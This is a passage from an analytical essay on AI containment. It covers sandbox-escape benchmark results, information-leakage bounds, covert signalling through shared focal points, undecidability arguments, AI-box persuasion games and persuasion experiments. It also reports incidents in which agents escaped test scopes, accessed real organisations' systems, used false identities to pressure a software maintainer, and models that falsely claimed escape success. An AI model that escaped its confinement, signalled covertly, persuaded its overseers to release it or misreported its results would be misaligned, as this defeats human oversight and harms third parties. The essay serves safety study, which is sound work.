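| AISI | Tools, host and network separately | Case-by-case decision by managers and technical leads | None in the published outline |
| METR | Restrictions on an agent's sandbox | Automatic check when a test starts | A data cap on one type of sandbox |
| Turchin | Successive defences used together | Arguments from safety engineering | An assumed chance of disaster per use |
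| Taxonomy in TechRadar | Strength of each layer | How the system enforces the restriction | Ranks from 0 to 4 |

### Letting models try to get out

Most of these grades depend on how the box is built. A more direct approach is to put an agent inside and see whether it escapes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, SandboxEscapeBench, which comes mostly from AISI. The agent starts in a container with a deliberate weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that gets out of the container still can't reach real systems. To succeed, the agent must submit the exact text of a short flag that is stored in the virtual machine outside the container. The test requires this proof because some models claim success when they have failed. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87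 per cent of the failed attempts that the researchers examined.

All 18 tasks are based on publicly known weaknesses. One expert rated their difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others gave similar ratings.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Kind of weakness | Estimated time for a security professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious mistake in the settings | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | Open to a well-known technique | 10 to 30 minutes |
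| 3 | 7 | Needs specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | 2 | Complex published flaw that needs research | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 5 | 3 | Flaw that needs deep knowledge of the system | 1 to 2 hours |

The agent is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness the container has. It can type commands and usually has administrator rights inside the container, and nobody is watching for an attack. Each model made five attempts at each task, or 90 in all. The limit per attempt was 2.5 million tokens in the original tests and 100 million when Marchand and colleagues later tested newer models. They report the number of failures for the newer models, and the success rates in the table are calculated from those numbers, assuming that each model again made 90 attempts.

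| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

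In the original tests, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at difficulty 3 and in none at difficulties 4 and 5. For Opus 4.5, these figures imply success in almost every attempt at the six easiest tasks. A later passage in the paper gives the model's overall success rate as 56 per cent. The failures at difficulties 4 and 5 are weaker evidence, because with only five attempts at each task, a model with a 45 per cent chance of success would still fail all five about once in 20.

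AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from March 2026, reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Within two months, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, had solved every task at least once in five attempts. Marchand and colleagues call the benchmark saturated and contrast this result with the 56 per cent for Opus 4.5, a model less than five months older. That comparison exaggerates the change, because Mythos Preview's figure is the share of tasks solved at least once, while Opus 4.5's is the share of attempts that succeeded. Mythos Preview also had 40 times as many tokens. However, it had crashed the sandbox in all 14 of its failed attempts, so it might have done better in a sturdier one.

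### What a success rate measures

A channel's capacity is the maximum rate at which it can carry information when the sender and receiver both know how to use it, whereas a success rate measures how often a particular agent, with a particular budget, finds and exploits a weakness. If a container's only link to the outside carries 1 bit per second, that capacity limits how much can leak while the container holds. An agent that breaks out onto a host with a 10-megabit connection can send data ten million times as fast, and the limit no longer applies. The success rate estimates how often this happens, but it doesn't measure leaks from a container that stays intact. Marchand and colleagues also exclude hardware side channels and attempts to persuade the operators.

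A low success rate doesn't always mean strong containment. GPT-5.2 scored much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, but it gave up before using all its tokens in 92 per cent of its failures, and about 46 per cent of its attempts contained language that looked like a refusal. It might do better if it were more willing to try. Success also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success rate on the hard tasks roughly doubled.

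Every container in the test had a deliberately planted weakness, so a high rate does not mean that a well-maintained container would fail as often. Careful settings and timely updates would remove most of these weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container's shared kernel is generally not a strong enough boundary, and that a virtual machine should be the minimum. By that standard, some of what Babcock and colleagues classed as light containment is now too weak even for ordinary security.

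These results go out of date quickly because the weaknesses stay the same while the models improve. The noisy fan's capacity is 0.19 bits per use whichever model controls it, but a container that held Opus 4.5 in November may not hold its successor in April. Once a model can solve every task, the test also can't measure improvement in later models. AISI keeps a private set of tasks, which at least prevents models from learning the answers from the public version.

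### Attaching a leakage figure to a tier

Each tier is too broad to have a single leakage figure. A virtual machine may have no network connection or a very fast one, and it counts as light containment either way. A figure would have to describe a particular box over a particular time. One of METR's optional sandboxes shows what this might look like. Its software records all data that cross the sandbox's boundary, in or out, and shuts the sandbox down after about 8 gibibytes. METR presents this as a limit on the recording, but it also limits leakage through the recorded connections to

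8 × 2³⁰ × 8 = 69 billion bits

An agent would need at least 117 of these sandboxes to copy out the trillion-weight model, but one is enough for 268 million 256-bit encryption keys.

A figure for the whole box would also have to include every route that the recording misses. Sandboxes on the same machine may be able to signal by slowing each other down. Some model providers also offer web searches that run on their own computers, where the sandbox's rules don't apply. METR advises treating these tools as network access.

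The figure would also need an estimate of how often the box breaks. Let e be the chance that the AI escapes, after which no limit on leakage applies. If the box holds, a message of k bits can raise the receiver's chance of success to at most 2ᵏ × p. If it breaks, he may be certain to succeed. His overall chance is therefore

q ≤ 2ᵏ × p + e

With a 20-bit message and a starting chance of one in a billion, the first term is about one in a thousand. If e is 5 per cent, the total is about 51 in a thousand, and shortening the message would hardly reduce it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that e is as small as the first term, meaning that the AI escapes less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without an escape. At a dollar each, these would cost only about $3,000, but the result would apply only to agents no more capable or persistent than those tested.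 An AI that could make many attempts while in the box would need a stricter limit on the chance of escape per attempt.

The Orange Book divided the checking between evaluators and accreditors. Evaluators examined the developer's analysis of the system, and the National Computer Security Center wanted independent evaluators to get the same results from the same information. Accreditors then decided how much leakage was acceptable where the system would be used. The Center separated these tasks because judging the threat requires knowing, or at least assuming, what the system will be used for.

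AI developers mostly test their own containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach. It also concludes from a breakout in July 2026 that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's safety advisers may review whether the combined protections are good enough, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Government testers' containment needs checking too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

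An outside body could take on both of the Orange Book's roles, but it would have to check k and e on different schedules. A sound bound on k holds until somebody changes the box or finds a channel the analysis missed. The estimate of e needs a new test each time before a stronger model goes in the box.

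## Whether a limit on bits is a limit on harm

Even with a sound bound on k and a box that never breaks, an operator knows how much information can get out but not how much damage it can do. Schroeder de Witt therefore distinguishes an information-theoretic guarantee, which limits the bits that the owner of Lampson's service can recover from the customer's data, from a harm-theoretic guarantee, which limits the worst harm the customer can suffer. He accepts that the standard methods can limit the bits, but argues that this limit no longer implies a limit on harm when the confined program can reason about consequences.

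### How one bit can do the damage

Suppose the customer sends the service a personal record of 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits. One of those bits shows whether she has a certain illness, and the service's owner wants to sell that fact to an insurer.

The argument depends on some capacity remaining. The customer can't rewrite the billing routine, so each bill can still carry up to 6 bits. Schroeder de Witt thinks this is usual, because a designer can reduce a channel's capacity but can't bring it to zero while keeping the system useful.

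He then assumes that the service and its owner share enough background to pick the same fact as the one that matters, even if they have never discussed it. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, or a focal point. Suppose two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100 without conferring. Random choices would match one time in 100, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100, and if everyone chose evenly among those three, one pair in three would match. A service that reads a medical record and an owner who receives the bill may likewise both pick the illness as the fact worth reporting.

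The last premise is that this fact has few possible values. Here it has two, so the service can charge an odd number of dollars for "yes" and an even number for "no", and the first bill reveals the answer. Twelve bills can carry at most 72 bits, and a program that leaked that many randomly chosen bits of the record over a year would have only a 0.09 per cent chance of leaking the one about the illness. Schroeder de Witt's other examples of damaging facts are whether somebody is likely to default on a loan, belongs to a protected category or meets a security-sensitive criterion.

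A bit can also trigger an action without revealing a fact about anyone. Schroeder de Witt traces this idea to the economist Robert Aumann, who showed in 1974 how a mediator's private recommendations can coordinate several players. A traffic light coordinates drivers in a similar way. Copies of an AI outside the box might have prepared an attack that works only if they all start on the same day. One bit from inside could then be the signal to start.

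This is arguably just data compression, with shared background serving as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt largely agrees, and says his concern is how the sender decides what to keep. But he overstates the contrast with ordinary software, because a dishonest programmer can write a program that reports the customer's credit score through the bill, and can tell the owner how to read it. A reasoning agent can also find a damaging fact that no programmer foresaw, and perhaps signal it to someone without any prior agreement.

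### Three conditions, tested on a boxed language model

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer can also show at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared background that would make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact they could choose.

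A capable language model probably fails the condition about strategy, which concerns what the model can do, not whether it intends harm. Developers want the skills involved, such as planning and predicting what others will think. A model too weak to plan would pass, but it would hardly need containment. A designer also can't check a trained model against a complete specification of its behaviour, because none exists. Schroeder de Witt allows that good goals could keep a strategic model from doing harm, but the customer's safety would then depend on those goals and not on the limit in bits.

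The condition about shared background is more promising, because a boxed model may have nobody outside waiting for a signal. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how well models coordinate without communicating. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, shuffled the order of the answers, and measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer. In the main comparison, seven models told to coordinate did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models had particular trouble when the obvious answer depended on culture, although a prompt asking for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level. More reasoning didn't help. One model often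 wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever answer was listed first.

Models from the same family agreed with one another more often, so a boxed model could probably signal more easily to a copy of itself than to a human stranger. If the developer already sells the model to the public, many such copies exist. But none of these experiments required a model to pick out a damaging fact or hide a message, so they support Schroeder de Witt's premise only indirectly.

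A sender with spare capacity may not need a Schelling point for the question, because it can send the question along with the answer. The word "default" takes 56 bits at eight bits a character, which leaves 16 of the year's 72 bits for the answer and anything else. The two sides would still need a way to turn bills into letters.

Testing whether a receiver exists is also hard. An overseer could pose as an accomplice and see whether the model responds, but Schroeder de Witt points out that this test fails once agents can authenticate their messages, since the overseer can't prove that it is the real partner. The condition also covers only receivers who understand a signal, so it offers no protection against a model that persuades an operator in plain words.

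Whether a box meets the capacity condition depends on the kind of harm. A thief who wants to run a stolen model needs a large part of its weights, so an upload limit can easily keep the leak below what he needs. But a yes/no fact has at most 1 bit of entropy, and a rare one has less. Whether a person has an illness that affects one in 100 people has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and a box that lets out a single yes/no answer of the model's choosing can already leak up to 1 bit.

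Even a box that meets this condition can allow serious harm. Suppose the customer's safeguards block nine out of ten signals that mean "yes" and never create a false one. The channel's capacity is then 0.055 bits per use, which is below 0.08. But if the service makes one attempt for each customer, it still identifies with certainty one in ten of those who have the illness. The safeguards cut the expected harm by 90 per cent without reducing the worst case. A second attempt would raise the total capacity to 0.11 bits, which would break the condition.

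In the same note, Schroeder de Witt also sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact. For a strategic sender, he says, this means removing the channel. Designers should use the stricter requirement, though few useful boxes could meet it.

### Where the 2ᵏ bound protects and where it doesn't

The 2ᵏ bound does not depend on the conditions about strategy and shared background. For any sender and any code, a message can raise the receiver's chance of success by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

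Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already weight leakage by its value to an adversary. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions, which can reward an observer for guessing one property of a secret. He objects that the analyst has to specify what the adversary wants, whereas strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact for themselves. That criticism is fair for an analysis with a single gain function, but maximal leakage, as Issa and colleagues define it, takes the worst case over every feature of the data. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the approach to a wider class of gains. The theory therefore covers a sender who picks the worst fact, but it limits only the factor by which a leak can multiply an adversary's expected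 gain, not the amount of harm.

Suppose the same customer record also contains a recovery code for a bank account, made of 12 random letters and digits. With 62 possible characters in each place, there are 3.2 × 10²¹ possible codes. If the service can send 20 bits, then however it chooses them, the owner's chance of entering the right code in one try is at most about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵. If the account holds $1 million, the expected theft is less than a billionth of a dollar.

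An insurer earns $1,000 from each healthy customer and loses $50,000 on each one who is ill. If one customer in 100 is ill and he can't tell which, he earns $490 per customer on average by insuring everyone, including the woman who is ill. If the service's owner sends him one bit revealing her illness, he refuses her, so that bit raises her chance of being refused from zero to certainty.

The bound doesn't prevent this, because the insurer, like the guard who holds the key to the box, could always have acted. So p was already 1, and the message only gave him a reason to act.

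To turn the bound into a limit on harm, a designer also needs a figure for the damage. If D is the most damage that a successful receiver can do, then

expected harm ≤ 2ᵏ × p × D

as long as 2ᵏ × p is below 1. Above that, the formula allows the whole of D. A strategic sender will look for the outcome where p and D are both large, so p has to be the receiver's best chance of causing any of the harms in question, not a typical one. For the recovery code, reducing k by one bit halves the limit. For the illness, it makes no difference unless k falls to zero.

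The customer would do better to keep the illness out of the data she sends, if the service can work without it. A law that stopped insurers from acting on such information would reduce D instead. Schroeder de Witt also favours measures outside the channel, such as changing the agents' incentives and common knowledge, though he concedes that it is unclear what tools could control common knowledge.

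### Can anyone decide whether a program will do harm?

An operator who can't infer safety from a count of bits might instead examine the AI and try to predict what it will do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no general procedure can do this. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a particular input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program and input.

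Suppose somebody had a checker, Harm(R, D), that always reported correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms people.

The program reaches its second step only if T stops. The proof treats T as isolated from the outside world, so T itself can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if and only if T stops, so anyone with the checker could use it to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such checker exists.

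Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain the difficulty by describing a program that contains a copy of the checker. The program runs this copy on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it could simulate any program, that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible checker. In the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that if the checker never finished,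 its operators couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the machine.

This definition of containment is demanding because the strategy has to allow every harmless action as well as stop every harmful one. An operator could instead give the checker an hour and refuse to run anything it hadn't proved safe by then. This policy would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that approximate methods may work with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

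*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, questions whether the theorem applies to the machines people will actually build. It objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change, but CSER replies that those problems aren't arbitrary either. That seems right as a point of logic, but nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable AI that people can prove is safe. CSER also warns that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

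Real computers also have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all their possible states. Melo and colleagues reply that the checker would need a much larger computer, and checking that computer's safety would require a larger one still. A network that always stops could be tested on every input, but a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and forcing them to stop after a fixed number of steps. The step limit matters most for agents, because a program that repeatedly calls a language model may never stop, even if each call does.

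*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* raises a different objection. A program could write a secret in its memory, where an observer reads it, then erase the secret and give the same harmless answer as an honest program. Such a program is not contained under the paper's definition. Rice's theorem, which Alfonseca and colleagues also cite, covers only properties of a program's input and output, so it can't show that containment in this wider sense is undecidable. The paper nevertheless describes it as probably undecidable.

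### Why a capacity limit needs no prediction

A designer can still limit capacity. Suppose the only way out of HaltHarm's box is a simple gate that releases one yes or no at a fixed time, with "no" as the default, and then disconnects the box. At most 1 bit gets out whether or not T ever stops, so nobody has to predict whether it will. Engineers must verify the gate and the hardware around it, but the gate is a particular program that always stops, so it is a good candidate for proof. Alfonseca and colleagues' argument depends on this kind of isolation, since they assume that T can do no harm while it runs.

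Melo and colleagues describe a filter that judges answers by their consequences, replacing any output that a "judge" program rejects with a safe substitute. For an AI that always stops, this guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard, but they admit that the main difficulty is defining that standard. The judge would accept a bill for $131 unless it had the information that an odd number meant "ill". The simple gate can limit the answer to 1 bit without that information, but it would let that bit through to the insurer.

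## Persuasion of gatekeepers and other routes that bit counts miss

A gatekeeper, the person who supervises a boxed AI and could release it, usually has good reasons to refuse. The AI would therefore have to persuade the gatekeeper, whereas an insurer who learns of a customer's illness already has a financial reason to turn the customer away. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky devised a game to test whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it.

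### The AI-box games

Two people chat privately by text for at least two hours, one playing a boxed AI of superhuman intelligence and the other its gatekeeper. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to let the AI out, and otherwise pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI and won against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake.

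The players in these games had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules for future games. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer real money. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released, or by persuading him to accept a gift, such as a blueprint, that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but he has to keep talking. He must decide alone, without consulting real friends. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply that it has provided one.

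Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he played three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky won three of the five games. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. He won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games, but this is weak evidence that higher stakes make gatekeepers harder to persuade. If three wins fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30 per cent of the time. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game also said later that he had meant to ignore the money because he was curious about the methods.

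Other people have played with mixed results. LessWrong reports that Justin Corwin played 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself, and that he too got out in many of them but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage describes winning once as the AI, after an earlier loss, and once as gatekeeper. For his win as the AI, he had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to consider each argument and couldn't do anything else at the same time. Someone who had read the logs confirmed that both players followed the rules. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI, against the players who had bid the most money. Another account is titled *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player reports that the gatekeeper found the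 game uninteresting.

Yudkowsky's rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that readers of a transcript would tell themselves that its arguments wouldn't have convinced them. This is a reasonable concern, because a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But secrecy also means that outsiders have to take the players' word for the result and can't tell whether an argument would work on a trained guard or only on somebody enjoying a game.

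The players were also unusual, and a laboratory would presumably choose its guards for other qualities. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, although he thought his last three opponents were mostly curious. The player who lost to Tuxedage was curious too.

Yudkowsky said that the AI-box games were meant to refute people who couldn't imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds. One honest release is enough to do that, but not to estimate how often a real guard would give in, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The games could understate that rate because a superhuman AI should argue better than Yudkowsky, or overstate it because a real guard has more to lose than $10 and can leave the room.

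### The 2ᵏ bound for a human reader

The 2ᵏ bound gave no protection when the receiver was a guard, because p was his best possible chance of opening the box, and he holds the key. It becomes useful again if we start from what he would actually do. Let r be the chance that he releases the AI after a message chosen at random from everything the channel can carry, and let q be the chance after the best possible message. A random k-bit message is the best one once in every 2ᵏ times, so

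q ≤ 2ᵏ × r

Suppose a scientist asks the AI only which of two drugs to test first, and the chance r that she releases the AI after a random set of answers is one in a million. The table uses the same r for longer messages.

| What the AI may send | k | Largest factor | Highest possible chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 1 | 2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Ten yes/no answers | 10 | 1,024 | About 1 in 1,000 |
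| 20 yes/no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 | No limit |
| "I can cure your child" | 168 | 4 × 10⁵⁰ | No limit |
| One page of text | 24,000 | A number with 7,225 digits | No limit |

This gives real information about a person without any theory of psychology when there are only a few answers, but it is useless for a page. Most random pages are gibberish, so r would be far below one in a million. But to keep q under one in a thousand, r would have to be less than one divided by a number with 7,228 digits, and no experiment could show that. If some page would persuade the scientist, testers will never find it by showing her random pages.

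Measuring r takes many trials, even for short messages. To show with 95 per cent confidence that one yes/no answer has at most a 1 per cent chance of causing a release, testers would need about 600 trials with random answers and no releases. For ten yes/no answers they would need about 307,000 trials, equivalent to 300 for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers.

The value of r also depends on the question. If the scientist asks "Should I let you out?" and intends to follow the advice, a random answer releases the AI half the time, and one bit is enough to make release certain. A designer therefore has to restrict the questions as well as the answers, as Yampolskiy's protocol does.

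Persuasion depends on things that a bit count leaves out. "There is a fire" and "There is a file" both have 15 characters, or 120 bits, but only the first will make a guard leave his chair, and even that won't work if he knows somebody is testing the alarms. If an AI makes the same plea every night, the guard can predict it, so by Shannon's measure the tenth plea carries no information, even though it may be the one that wears him down.

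### What experiments on persuasion measure

Researchers can instead measure persuasion directly by letting an AI talk to people and recording what changes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI or a human, assigned at random, and participants weren't told which. In a typical conversation, which lasted 14 minutes, the participant sent six messages and got a reply to each. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

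The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

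| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

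In a separate analysis in the paper, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was reliably larger than the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

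The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed. This is the most relevant result for a designer who wants to limit an AI's output. The ordinary AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the restricted version averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, close to the debaters' own figures.

At six characters a word and eight bits a character, the ordinary AI sent about 92,000 bits per conversation and the restricted one about 17,000. That is about four-fifths fewer bits, but the shift in opinion fell only from about 13.8 points to 9.6. The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a champion debater, which is worrying if it is talking to a gatekeeper. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

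Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it could make. The ordinary AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average effect, and it predicted the effect better than the number of words did. This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random.

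In the experiment's graph, persuasion rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount, roughly 2.6 points judging by the two versions of the AI. The 2ᵏ bound, by contrast, allows the chance of success to double with each extra bit. The two are consistent because the bound has to allow for the best possible message, while the experiment measured typical messages from current models.

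The experiment didn't vary the number of turns. The two versions of the AI held conversations of almost the same length, 6.5 and 6.4 turns, so the ordinary one didn't win by keeping people talking longer. The researchers also didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, which they leave to future work.

### From a changed opinion to an opened box

These figures don't measure the probability that a gatekeeper would release an AI. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and they didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. They lost nothing by changing a rating, and only £1 by giving away their whole bonus. A gatekeeper who releases an AI breaks a rule he has agreed to keep, and may lose his job or worse. Hackenburg and colleagues also point to earlier work in which effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which conversations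 full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. An AI that is good at changing opinions may therefore be no better than average at persuading a gatekeeper to release it.

The experiments may also understate the danger, because a gatekeeper may talk to the same AI for months and the AI needs to succeed only once. If ten guards each talk to it once a day, 250 days a year, and each conversation has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in its release, the chance of at least one release within the year is 92 per cent.

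Temporary persuasion would still be enough to get an AI released. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, or any effect on donations. This fading is reassuring for elections, but a gatekeeper who regrets releasing an AI the next morning may be unable to reverse the decision. The gatekeeper who released Tuxedage later disowned the decision and described having been put into a temporary phase of wanting to let the AI out.

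Directly measuring how often an AI persuades its guards to release it would require guards who believe the situation is real, an AI that is trying to get out, and a count of releases per conversation. The study could break down its results by model, length of contact and what the AI was allowed to say. It would give a laboratory an estimate of the relevant quantity, the release rate, which neither a bit count nor an opinion survey can provide.

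### Releases that need no message

If a designer closes the AI's channel completely, k is 0 and the bound becomes q ≤ r. The remaining risk is that somebody releases the AI without having heard from it.

An employee might release the AI because he thinks that confining it is cruel or that the world needs its help. Suppose 200 people have the necessary access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this in a given year. The laboratory then faces a risk of about 2 per cent a year. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, restricting the AI's answers would not reduce this risk.

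Theft can also bypass the count. With uploads limited to 1 megabit per second, copying the trillion-weight model out through the network takes 93 days. But the model is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it and walks out within an hour has moved data at 2.2 billion bits per second, over 2,000 times the limit. The limit is still worth having, because it forces a remote attacker to find somebody inside the building, but the 93-day estimate covers only the limited connection.

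People may also open a box to make the work easier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in July 2026 in which the institute set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

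Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. That implies Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The figure describes only this exercise, not the model in general. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. In several runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope.

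AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. An accurate measurement of the sandbox's leaks would not have covered the episode, because the agents used a connection people had given them. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

The maintainer is also the closest example in these sources of a real-life gatekeeper, having neither volunteered for a game nor received any warning. One refusal is weak evidence of safety, since even an approach that works nine times in ten sometimes fails. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

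A box can also be left open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. In one incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Two of the organisations had not noticed the access until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

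Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found these incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. That ratio doesn't measure how often a misconfigured box fails. The review covered every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of those models may never have looked for it or needed it.

Anthropic's models got out through an open path, whereas the models in OpenAI's breakout the same month exploited an unknown software flaw. Anthropic calls its own incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. It has an interest in that interpretation, and was still discussing an independent review with METR. The distinction matters little for calculating containment in bits. On paper, the internet connection had a capacity of zero bits per second, but the actual environment had an open connection.

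### What the remedies achieve

The obvious defence against persuasion is to require several gatekeepers to agree. If an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading each guard, and all three must consent, its chance of getting out falls to one in a thousand. If any of the three can open the box alone, it rises to 27 per cent. As with Turchin's levels of defence, both figures assume independence, but one argument may work on all three guards, or a persuaded guard may help to persuade the others. Choosing guards of different ages or politics may not help much, because in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues the AI's lead over human persuaders held on all ten policies and in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Yudkowsky suggested playing his game against a committee, but left that to others. Given the false identities in AISI's incident, a committee would also need to be sure that each vote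 came from a real colleague.

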